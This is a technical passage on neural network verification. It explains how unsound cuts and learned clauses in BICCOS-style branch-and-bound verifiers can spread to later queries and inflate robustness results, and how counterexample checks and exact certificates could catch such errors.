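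Strengthening can make a false cut more harmful, because a cut with fewer neurons can hide more counterexamples. Removing splits tends to lower the bound, so a rounding error that barely turned a negative bound positive will often be too small to pass the new test. A systematic error is more dangerous. If an upper bound on some neuron is too low, it can make the bounds of many branches too high, and the strengthened cut may pass because of the same error.

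BICCOS uses its existing cuts when it tests new ones, so a false cut can help produce others. If every other step is correct, these later cuts exclude only counterexamples that the false cut already excludes, because any counterexample that satisfies the false cut also satisfies every other constraint used to derive them. But deleting the false cut later may not bring the excluded counterexamples back, because the cuts derived from it may still exclude them. To repair the search, the verifier would need a record of which cuts depend on which.

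A false clause carries over to every refinement of the query that produced it. In the radius search, it can make the verifier return UNSAT at a smaller radius where the correct answer is SAT. The search then treats that radius as proven safe and only looks at larger ones, so the final answer overstates how robust the network is. In input splitting, all the smaller regions inherit the clause, and their UNSAT answers can agree because they share the same mistake.

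A verifier can easily catch some false conclusions by running each counterexample it finds through the network and checking the neurons' phases against the cuts and clauses it has learned. A valid cut or clause must hold for every counterexample to its query. This check suits the radius search because its inherited clauses come from queries that ended with a counterexample. But each counterexample tests only one combination of phases, and a query wrongly reported as UNSAT provides no counterexample to check.

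Exact certificates for the reused conclusions would catch far more errors, and relatively few would be needed. The basic version of BICCOS generated an average of 91 to 169 cuts per hard query but often visited thousands of branches. A checker could confirm the multipliers behind each cut once, however many branches the cut helps to prune. This would prevent the reuse of false cuts, but the final UNSAT would still depend on the unchecked bounds of all the other pruned branches.
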